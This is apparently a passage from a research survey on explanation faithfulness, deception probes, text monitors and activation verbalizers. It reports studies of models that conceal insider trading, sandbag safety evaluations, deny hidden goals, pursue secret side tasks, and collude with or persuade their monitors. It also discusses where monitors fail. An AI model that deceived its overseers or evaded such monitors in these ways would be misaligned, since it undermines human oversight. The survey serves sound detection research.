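Free-text explanations can give the answer away more directly. If a model answers "exhaustion" and explains that marathon runners get exhausted, a reader can recover the answer without learning much about how the model reached it. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how much such explanations help an observer predict a model's outputs, apart from this leakage. How well the observer can predict them is called simulatability, and the observer in this study, called the simulator, was the language model T5.

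The simulator makes three predictions of the model's answer to each question: one from the question alone, one from the explanation alone, and one from both. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Put a case in the leaking group if the simulator gets the answer right from the explanation alone, and in the non-leaking group otherwise.
2. Within each group, subtract the simulator's accuracy with the question alone from its accuracy with both.
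3. Average the two results, giving each group equal weight.

Write x for the question, e for the explanation and ŷ for the model's answer, and let 1[ŷ | …] be 1 if the simulator predicts ŷ correctly from the listed information and 0 if it does not. The leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, is

LAS = ½ × (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

where LAS₁ is the average of 1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x] over the leaking cases, and LAS₀ is the same average over the non-leaking ones.

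Hase and colleagues applied this to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and to SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared human explanations with those from four systems. Accuracy is how often the simulator predicts correctly when it has both the question and the explanation.

| Source of explanations | SNLI: accuracy | SNLI: LAS | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | CommonsenseQA: LAS |
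|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| Model explains every option, then chooses | 99.8% | 6.7 | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| Model answers, then explains its answer | 100.0% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Model explains, then answers | 93.9% | 0.6 | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| Model answers and explains separately | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |

On CommonsenseQA, the explanations that led to the highest accuracy had no clear benefit after the adjustment. The model wrote them after choosing its answer, so it could easily include the answer in the explanation.

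People may also prefer explanations that leak the answer. When Hase and colleagues paid online workers to rate the explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could guess the answer from the explanation alone. They do not treat leakage as a fault in itself, and they estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 97% on SNLI.

The scores depend on which language model acts as the simulator. With a different model, the score for human explanations on SNLI fell from 4.3 to −1.1. Three of the researchers also acted as simulators on 600 cases. Their judgements of leakage agreed fairly well with T5's, with a correlation of 0.53, but for how much individual explanations helped, the correlation was only 0.29.

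### A bad control inside the score

Hase and colleagues justify the split in causal terms. An explanation can help the simulator through its meaning or by restating the answer, and controlling for leakage is supposed to remove the second effect. But they infer leakage from whether the simulator guessed correctly using the explanation, which depends on the explanation's meaning as well as on the model's answer. Their measure of leakage is therefore a consequence of what they want to measure, like the self-report in the hint experiment.

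Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-option questions. Given only the question, the simulator has to guess the model's answer and is right half the time. The explanations never state the answer, but their reasons point to the model's actual answer in 800 cases and to the other option in 200. If the simulator always follows the reasons, its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%.

The 800 cases with correct pointers all go into the leaking group, where accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. The other 200 all go into the non-leaking group, where it falls from 50% to 0%. The LAS is

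½ × (50 − 50) = 0

A score of zero would be fair if the explanations were just unreliable copies of the answer, but the same calculation also gives zero to explanations with good reasons that a reader can follow without seeing the question. This happens because sorting by whether the simulator guessed correctly puts the successful explanations in one group and the misleading ones in the other.

Equal weighting makes this worse when one group is small. If 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half the score. Hase and colleagues report that the model that answered and explained separately scored low because non-leaking explanations misled the simulator. Some of those explanations may have been bad, but a group defined by the simulator's wrong guesses will contain a disproportionate share of bad explanations, whatever their source.

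Hase and colleagues tested whether two groups were too few by sorting explanations into up to 100 levels of leakage. The scores typically changed by less than a point, which suggests that two groups are enough. But the finer levels still depend on how well the simulator predicts the answer from the explanation, so they have the same underlying problem.

An explanation can still earn credit under LAS when it and the question are informative only together. For example, "The second option is a special case of the first" reveals nothing about the answer by itself, but it may be decisive for someone who can see the options. LAS is best suited to detecting this kind of benefit. It is less suited to distinguishing an explanation that states the answer from one whose reasons make the answer obvious.

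A researcher can avoid this difficulty by withholding the explanation at test time. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2021) train a student model to imitate a teacher model and show it the teacher's explanations only during training. If the student then imitates the teacher better on new cases, the explanations must have helped it learn something that carries over. An answer hidden in a test case's explanation can't help, because the student never receives that explanation.

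### Asking about new inputs

Another solution is to test the explanation on a different question, which Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. An explanation that only repeats "eagles can fly" doesn't help the reader predict what the model will say about penguins.

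Chen and colleagues had language models write new questions related to each explanation. Readers then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. They could use common sense to fill gaps but had to follow the explanation wherever it applied, even if it was false. The explanation's precision is the share of these inferred answers that match the model's actual answers. A second measure, generality, is higher when the questions an explanation covers are more varied.

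In one example, GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. When asked whether it would be hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was factually sensible but led readers to expect a yes to the second question.

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81.1% when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained afterwards. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 77.3% and 76.8%. Chen and colleagues had expected reasoning written before the answer to be more precise, because the answer could depend on it, but they found no clear difference.

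Precision was also almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation. The correlation was about 0.01, compared with 0.39 between different people's plausibility ratings. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to make those explanations more informative. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap when models had to edit an input so that their own decision would change. One style of prompt produced edits that were smaller and closer to what people considered important, but less likely to change the decision.

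A precision of around 80% is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well readers could predict the new answers without the explanation. The models answered 75.9% of the original questions correctly. If the new questions were about as difficult, a reader who ignored the explanation but knew the right answers might have predicted the models almost as well. Chen and colleagues did show that readers used the explanations, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the models had to defend the option they had not chosen. This result shows that a bad explanation can mislead readers, but it doesn't measure how much a normal one helps them.

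### The gain from a self-explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) add the missing comparison in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models read short descriptions of people and made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. They also responded to moral dilemmas. In each case, the model gave an answer and an explanation, and five other language models then predicted its answer to a second case that differed from the first in at most two respects.

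These predictors always had the first case and the model's answer to it. They made one prediction without the explanation and one with it, so an explanation that merely restated the first answer would add nothing. Mayne and colleagues report the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved, which they call the normalised simulatability gain:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

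For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is 35% of the improvement needed to reach 100%. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor could have achieved 78% of the improvement for one model and 91% for another, compared with about 35% for both with the explanations.

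Results varied widely by task. Explanations achieved 43% of the possible improvement in predictions on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

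How much an explanation adds also depends on which model reads it. Explanations raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9% for Qwen3-32B, one of the weaker predictors, and from 79.4% to 84.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger one. Gemini 3 Flash also gained less relative to its room for improvement, closing about 23% of the gap to 100% accuracy, compared with 34% for Qwen3-32B.

Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to wrongly predict that the model's answer would change. When the answer stayed the same in the second case, Qwen3-32B predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. An explanation could reduce this error by highlighting the most important considerations, without revealing anything particular about the model that wrote it.

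*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes a similar comparison, measuring how well human readers and language models predict answers to follow-up questions before and after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too.

### A model's own explanation against another's

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much by replacing each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family and chose predictors from outside both families. The table shows the share of the possible improvement that each kind of explanation achieved.

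| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

A model's own explanation was better than another model's in all five families, and the confidence intervals exclude zero. But the other model's explanation achieved between 88% and 95% of the same gain, so most of the benefit didn't require access to the model being explained. Someone who measured only the gain from self-explanations could easily mistake general knowledge about heart disease or incomes for insight into a particular model.

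Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to privileged self-knowledge. Some of it may instead come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which the other model did not have. Gemma 3 models do not write such reasoning, so it cannot explain their advantage, although that family's advantage was also the smallest.

A model's explanation could also predict its later answers better than another model's explanation does because the explanation and the answers reflect the same general tendency. For example, a model that generally gives a lot of weight to age will tend to mention age in its explanations and to change its answers when age changes. Even if the explanation draws on nothing about how the model reached a particular answer, it would still be useful to someone predicting the model's behaviour.

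The comparison also sets a fairly low standard for the outside observer. The other model was explaining its own matching answer and had no chance to study the first model's answers to other cases. An observer who could question the first model hundreds of times might discover that it gives a lot of weight to age and write a better explanation than the model does. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that cannot be derived from a model's inputs and outputs, but their experiment shows only that they contain information missing from the other model's explanation. By Li and colleagues' standard, the information is privileged only if someone who can prompt the model could not obtain it.

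### Training models to write more predictive explanations

Researchers can also train models to give better accounts of what affects their answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used results from experiments in which researchers edited prompts and observed how a model's behaviour changed. Two models trained to predict such effects on their own behaviour became much better at it, and also improved at predicting the effects of planted hints. The paper calls these predictions self-explanations but explicitly does not claim that they come from introspection.

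Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a model's visible reasoning. In one version, they add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and record the model's answers with and without it. A simulator reads the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer, and predicts what the model would have answered without the cue. Training rewards reasoning that leads to a correct prediction. If the reasoning leads the simulator to a wrong prediction, the model rewrites it to be explicit about the cue's influence, and the researchers train on the successful rewrites.

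Hase and Potts compare this simulator with one given the question and the answer but not the reasoning. The comparison matters because training could also make the answers themselves easier to predict. On SNLI questions with cues, training raised the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms on fewer than 3% of uninfluenced answers. The simulator without the reasoning did not improve, so the gain came from the model's written reasoning.

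For example, one model was asked after training whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut. Its reasoning favoured "yes", but then included a statement that the model would change its response to match the user's opinion, and it answered "no". Before training, its reasoning did not mention the influence of that opinion.

The training helped less with cues against an option, such as a note marking it incorrect. Hase and Potts combined the catch rate and the false-alarm rate into a score out of 100. Training raised the score from 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53 to 57 for cues against one.

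In the other version, there is no planted cue, and the simulator has to predict the model's answers to related questions written by a language model. Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator couldn't do well by giving its own answers. Training improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets in the main experiment, the improvement did not come from the reasoning. The simulator that never read the reasoning also improved, because the model's answers had become more consistent.

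## Do probes see more than a reader of the transcript?

A probe reads activations, so it could detect things that no reader of the transcript would notice. But it might detect only what the text already shows. Researchers can find out which by comparing the probe with a text-only baseline, much as Hase and Potts compared a simulator that read a model's reasoning with one that did not. Deception is a good test case because several groups have run probes and text readers on the same conversations.

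### A probe trained on two instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. Their main probe learned from pairs of conversations that differed in one instruction. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the instruction tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers supply the same factual statement as the response in both conversations, and use the activations from all but its last five tokens. The remaining text may be only "The blue whale is the", which isn't yet true or false, so the probe has to rely on whatever the instruction changed in the activations.

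Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe in more realistic situations, including one where Llama conceals insider trading and another where it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

Those catch rates may be too high. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the released code set the threshold from single-token scores pooled across ordinary responses, although the probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens. When they set the threshold from whole-response scores instead, the catch rate on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. A separate reproduction in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) caught 86.7% on the same test. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend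 on a threshold, was 0.963, in line with the original.

Even a probe with a perfect AUROC might find nothing that the text did not show. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the transcripts and asked whether Llama had responded deceptively. According to *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of its own study, the best probes did about as well as GPT-4o, although the team had put more work into refining the probes. The deception in these tests was generally obvious from the full transcript. For example, someone who has read about the illegal trade can recognise the lie about it. The summary leaves harder cases, such as a model that underperforms on purpose without any visible reasoning, to future work.

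The probe also gave high scores to some honest confessions of earlier deception, and much lower scores to ordinary chat. Apollo Research suggests that the probe may partly detect text related to deception, whether or not the text is deceptive, which would explain why it misjudged these confessions.

### The gain from adding a probe to a text monitor

*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) evaluates a probe by how much it improves a monitor that already has the text. The paper calls this improvement the black-to-white performance boost, because a black-box monitor sees only text and a white-box monitor also gets information from inside the model.

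In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each response and judged whether it was deceptive, with or without the Apollo probe's scores for individual tokens. The five sets of test cases covered role-plays that reward lying, insider trading, deliberate underperformance, code with backdoors, and responses that mix a lie with honest claims.

Claude generally did better with the probe scores, except on the backdoored code, where it would have done better to ignore them. Parrack and colleagues call the boosts "weak but encouraging". The gain was small even though the probe on its own had an average AUROC of 0.94 and caught 97% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate.

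The boost is similar to conditional probing, with a language model as the reader. That reader can do worse with a score than without it if it gives the score too much weight, as Claude did with the code. A small boost may mean that the probe adds little or that the reader uses the probe's score badly. Fitting a simple formula to the two scores on separate training cases would help distinguish these explanations. Results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, may also not hold for a stronger reader.

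### What deception probes respond to

A probe can learn any cue that separates honest from deceptive examples in its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cues in eight earlier probes with tests in which the usual cue points to the wrong label.

In the obedience test, the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which follows the instruction but is false. In the likelihood test, the prompt contains a series of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model comes to treat a false answer as the more likely continuation. In the third test, the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, and who may or may not say so. Each of the eight probes failed at least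 one test.

The researchers also had three models answer factual questions while playing characters such as a flat-earther. At first, the false answers followed the character's prompt and the true ones followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could distinguish them using only the prompt. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the character's prompt, many of the probes failed. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three cue tests and was the best at separating true answers from false ones. The earlier failures therefore came more from the training data than from the use of linear probes.

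Natarajan and colleagues found that small changes in that data can greatly affect a probe's performance. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other single factor explained more than 3%. With Apollo's original instructions, the average AUROC over ten sets of test cases was 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model is told to lie, but 0.374 on cases where the model contradicts known facts under pressure. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate honest responses as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

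Instructions about a specific kind of deception helped. A pair of instructions about lying under pressure raised the 0.374 score to 0.697, and using the best pair for each set of cases raised the average to 0.797. But Natarajan and colleagues chose each of those pairs from 23 after testing them all on the same cases, so some of the improvement is luck. A single pair chosen on separate data reached 0.721.

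Probes trained and tested on the same kind of case did far better, scoring at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. That could be because each kind of deception leaves its own trace in the activations, or because each set has telltale wording. Training a text classifier on the same examples would help show which explanation is right.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in the Gemma 3 family. The probes' AUROCs were at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on several styles raised the average AUROC back to 0.979–0.983 on styles not used in training. The probes still failed to transfer from one domain of deception to another.

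*Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* trained probes on role-playing and tested them on deliberate underperformance. The probes transferred badly, with AUROCs below 0.5 for all five models, but reversing their scores would have raised the AUROCs to between about 0.73 and 0.84. So the probes picked up something related to the new behaviour, but nobody could have known to reverse the scores without labelled examples of that behaviour.

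Like probes, fine-tuning can transfer poorly. Anthropic fine-tuned models to answer whether they had lied, which raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but only to about 0.70–0.75 on others. Larger models often did better when simply asked to judge, without any fine-tuning.

### Asking whether the last response was deceptive

Apollo Research also tried adding the question "Was your last response deceptive?" after each response and filling in the answer "No" before applying a probe. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes this kind of probe as an ordinary logistic regression on the activations at the final token. Apollo's probe separated deceptive responses from ordinary chat almost perfectly.

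At least three explanations are possible. The probe may detect that the conversation is about deception, which would be enough to distinguish it from ordinary chat. The question may instead prompt the model to review the conversation, so that its activations contain a judgment of it. In that case the model does much the same job as GPT-4o did, and the probe only reads off the result. Most interestingly, the activations may reflect what the model believes, including beliefs that the transcript doesn't reveal, and the probe may detect the conflict between those beliefs and the "No".

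Researchers could test whether the probe is only detecting the subject matter by running it on honest responses about the same subject, including confessions. To test whether the model is only reviewing the text, they could run a different model over the same transcript and train a probe on its activations. If that probe did equally well, the original model's activations would offer no advantage. Testing for hidden beliefs requires cases where the same words are a lie from one model and the truth from another.

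*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* found follow-up questions less effective than averaging over the whole response. But that study used probes Apollo had already trained, and Cooney and colleagues note that this differs from training a probe on the follow-up answers. They trained their own probe on conversations in which a model was honest, lied and then confessed, or lied and then denied it.

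Cooney and colleagues tested the follow-up probe and the Apollo probe on models trained to have a secret, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged as lies, so guessing gives 0.5. The follow-up probe scored 0.65, down from 0.81 on models that had only been prompted to lie. The Apollo probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A language model that also read the visible reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the secret, which favoured the language model.

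### The same denial from two models

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in this setting. They trained larger probes on 152,980 transcripts, most of them existing conversations with a follow-up question added. In the training examples, a reader can tell from the text alone whether the last answer is false.

The researchers run a probe on the follow-up answer twice, once filled in as "Yes" and once as "No", and subtract one score from the other. Anything that affects both scores equally cancels out. For example, if a conversation about deception adds 2 to each score, the difference stays the same.

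Their most informative test used two models, each trained to have a hidden goal. Both denied having a particular goal, but only one was lying. The researchers removed the visible reasoning, so a reader of the text could not tell the lies from the honest denials. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

Both models had been fine-tuned, so the probe can't be relying only on signs of fine-tuning, but it might still respond to traces of training on that particular goal. One model's behaviour depends on the customer. When the prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about renting computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. With free users it behaves normally. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers but flagged only 2% of its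 denials to free users. The model has the same weights in both cases, so the training alone didn't trigger the probe.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it deals with free users. If so, an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would miss the goal even with a good probe.

Probe AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models with hidden goals. The lowest was 0.63, for a model trained to do badly at mathematics, and it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The researchers kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the removed reasoning, so these lies are probably among the clearer cases.

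They also tried a simpler method that uses only the probabilities of the model's possible replies, comparing how likely it was to admit the lie with how likely it was to deny it. The median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The probabilities therefore reveal about as much as the activations do, even though the denial itself reveals nothing. Anyone who can query those probabilities can get much of this information without a probe, so it may not be privileged by Li and colleagues' standard.

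Two other tests in the paper are less convincing as evidence that probes have privileged information. In one, Chinese models make false statements about politically sensitive topics, and the probes detect these with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the labels by reading the answers as text, so a reader who knows the facts would not need the probe. It would help someone whose only text monitors share the same censorship. In the other test, a hint leads the model to abandon an answer it had given ten times out of ten. A reader who can answer the multiple-choice question can often guess that the model knew better.

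### Catching agents in the act

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on agents given an ordinary task and, in some episodes, a secret side task. Text monitors read each episode without the agent's reasoning or system prompt. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on one collection of scenarios, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. On another collection, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

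The difference was larger at a strict threshold of 1% false alarms. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe caught 73.0% of the steps from the start of the side task onwards, while Qwen monitoring its own text caught 30.2%. But with Kimi K3 as the agent, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% by reading text, and the best probe caught 64.5%. With Nemotron-3 Ultra as the agent and 5% false alarms, Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 88.9%, and the best probe caught 78.9%. These commercial monitors sometimes refused to read a step, and the researchers counted each refusal as an alarm.

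The text monitors were also at a disadvantage. The agent had read its secret instructions, so its activations could contain traces of them, while the monitors had to infer the side task from the agent's actions. A probe that detected only the instructions would have done badly, because steps before the side task began were labelled innocent. But information about the side task would still make it easier to recognise. Giving a monitor the system prompt would show how much of the probe's advantage came from text the monitor didn't have.

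### Correct answers and evaluation awareness

Comparisons on other targets often use weak baselines. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a probe to predict, before a model writes any code, whether that code will pass its tests. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. Length therefore can't be the whole explanation, but a programmer could judge a task's difficulty from much more than the length of the prompt.

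*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a probe that detects whether a model is being tested. The probe's AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) suggests that such baselines may be too simple. Ordinary probes in that study classified more than 94% of deployment prompts as tests when the prompts had the format of a benchmark. Probes learned to tell tests from deployment when the training data included both kinds of prompt, each with and without that format. The two studies used different probes, so the later one doesn't refute the earlier result, but outperforming a character count doesn't show that a probe detects testing rather than format.

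*HARISSA* (2026) compares a probe with a stronger baseline, a small language model trained to predict from each question whether another model would answer it correctly. The baseline's AUROC was 0.74 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, but only 0.53 on MedQA, a set of medical questions. The probe, which used the answering model's activations from before it answered, did better on every task. Its advantage makes sense for medicine, because the wording of a question doesn't show whether a particular model has learned the relevant fact.

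Kirin found that adding activations to a baseline that included features of the question raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on logic questions. It also compared 237 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, and the right answer took longer to reach its conclusion in 78% of them. The probe may therefore be responding partly to how much reasoning is left.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) test whether a probe needs activations from the model that answers. They trained probes to predict whether a model such as Qwen would answer a question correctly, using activations from either that model or another model that had read the same question. Across all questions, the other models' activations generally worked about as well. This could be because the activations reveal only how hard the question is, or because models tend to know the same things. The models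 were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none in mathematics.

This selection probably exaggerates the advantage. Suppose Llama's activations contain signs of whether Llama will succeed. A probe trained on those activations to predict Qwen's success across all the questions will learn to use these signs, because the two models usually succeed together. On the selected questions, Llama's success always means Qwen's failure, so using the signs makes the probe less accurate. Still, this distortion could occur only if activations contain information specific to one model, so the result on factual questions is evidence of some privileged information even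 if 5% is too high. The lack of any advantage in mathematics is more striking, since the selection should have favoured the model's own probe there too.

### The value of a probe that only matches

A probe can be worth having even if it doesn't beat a text monitor. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), FAR.AI's Deception Team argues that text monitors have limits that better prompting won't remove.

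One reason to use a probe is that a developer needs a monitor that is both capable and trustworthy. Researchers trained a model that judged the safety of transcripts accurately, except that it approved its own transcripts when they gave help with biological weapons. They trained another model to write code that worked only for the given test case and to defend it with a dubious argument. A weaker monitor accepted the code even after being warned about this trick. A linear probe has no goals, so it can't collude with the model or be persuaded by its arguments.

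The other limit is that the text may contain no evidence of deception. FAR.AI's example is a model trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question, and to deny this when asked. A monitor that reads only the denial can't tell that it is false, though one that read many of the model's physics answers could spot the habit. The team expects probes to do better because strategic deception, unlike a reflexive "no", probably requires the model to keep track of the truth it is hiding. They accept that a probe may pick up the wrong feature and may generalise less well than a language model with broad knowledge of the world.

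A simpler argument for probes is that they need less compute than text monitors. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues found in *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes for high-stakes conversations performed about as well as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters and used much less compute. Kramár and colleagues' probes for cyberattacks had a similar advantage.

Two tools with the same score can also make different mistakes. Suppose a text monitor and a probe each catch 900 of 1,000 deceptive responses and wrongly flag 1% of honest ones. If they miss the same 100, using both catches no more than using one. If their misses are independent, together they catch 990. Using both can also raise the false alarm rate to as much as 2% of honest responses, so the fair comparison is with a single tool whose threshold also allows 2%.

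## Do activation descriptions come from the activations?

Unlike a probe, which gives a score, a verbalizer writes sentences, which can be convincing yet reveal nothing about what the model computed. Suppose a researcher runs a model on the word "Japan", passes the activations to a verbalizer and asks which currency they encode. If the verbalizer answers "the yen", the model may have retrieved that fact. But the verbalizer is also a language model, so it may have recovered only the word "Japan" from the activations and supplied the yen from its own knowledge.

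### How activations become text

The simplest method, Patchscopes, needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target, the model under study. As Li and colleagues describe it, a researcher runs the target on a text and copies the activation at the last token. The researcher then runs the verbalizer on an unfinished prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and replaces one of the verbalizer's activations with the copied one. The description is whatever the verbalizer writes next.

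LatentQA trains the verbalizer on questions about a known instruction and gives it the activations of every token in the text. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2026) extends this training to a wider mix of tasks. An activation oracle answers any question a researcher types about a set of activations. The researcher puts a placeholder in the oracle's prompt for each activation, then rescales the activation and adds it to the oracle's own activation at that position. According to *current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), a critical study of the method, about 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples train the oracle to produce words that come before or after the activation's position in the text.

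In natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the verbalizer describes an activation without being given a question. The reconstructor then rebuilds the activation from this description, which can be up to about 500 tokens long. Both models start as copies of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the activations, so it started out as a summariser of the input. At that stage, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and training for reconstruction raised this to 60–80%.

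### A comparison with the input text

Li and colleagues began with a test that earlier studies had used to show that verbalizers work. The target reads a text that mentions something, such as a country, and the verbalizer has to state a related fact, such as its currency. The test covered six categories of facts, including athletes' sports and stars' constellations. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the same question and the input text, but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers for two models with 8 billion parameters.

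| Method | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Scores differed more on individual tasks than on average. With Llama, LatentQA did better than the text-only model on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and worse on foods' countries of origin (0.45 against 0.58). Because the averages are equal, a high score on this test is no evidence that the verbalizer found anything beyond the input text, though equal averages don't prove that it relied on that text.

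Li and colleagues then checked whether a verbalizer could have recovered the text. They trained another model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations, then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama. When the other model used activations from every token, Llama averaged 0.64 over the six categories, the same as LatentQA.

Text rebuilt from only one activation was much less accurate, and the average score was about 0.31 at best, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes had an easier test, because Li and colleagues followed earlier practice and counted it as correct if inserting the activation at any layer of the verbalizer produced the right answer. With a single layer, Patchscopes averaged about 0.10.

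### Facts that only the target has learned

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target on their biographies. Each person had a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. When these details suited the person's name, the LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers instead trained the target on biographies with the details shuffled among the people, the figure fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers fitted the original details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it had apparently been inferring them from the names.

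In the last version, the people and their details were all invented. LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes, even though Li and colleagues had confirmed that the target model had learned the facts.

They also trained the verbalizer on the missing facts, using a larger set of fantasy people. LatentQA then averaged 0.24 and Patchscopes 0.35 with a target trained on the same facts, and 0.27 and 0.37 with an ordinary Llama that wasn't. A faithful verbalizer should not have been able to recover the facts from the ordinary Llama's activations. Each attribute had only about ten possible values, so lucky guesses probably account for part of these scores, but the verbalizers evidently didn't need a target trained on the facts.

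The zeros are hard to interpret because the facts may not be present in the target's activations in an easily readable form. Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe on those activations, and it averaged only 0.25, about the same as LatentQA. If the facts aren't readable there, missing them doesn't show that a verbalizer reads activations badly. The result with the ordinary Llama doesn't have this problem, because facts the target never learned can't be in its activations. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they trained only 8-billion-parameter models, so larger or better-trained verbalizers might do better.

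### Models with secrets

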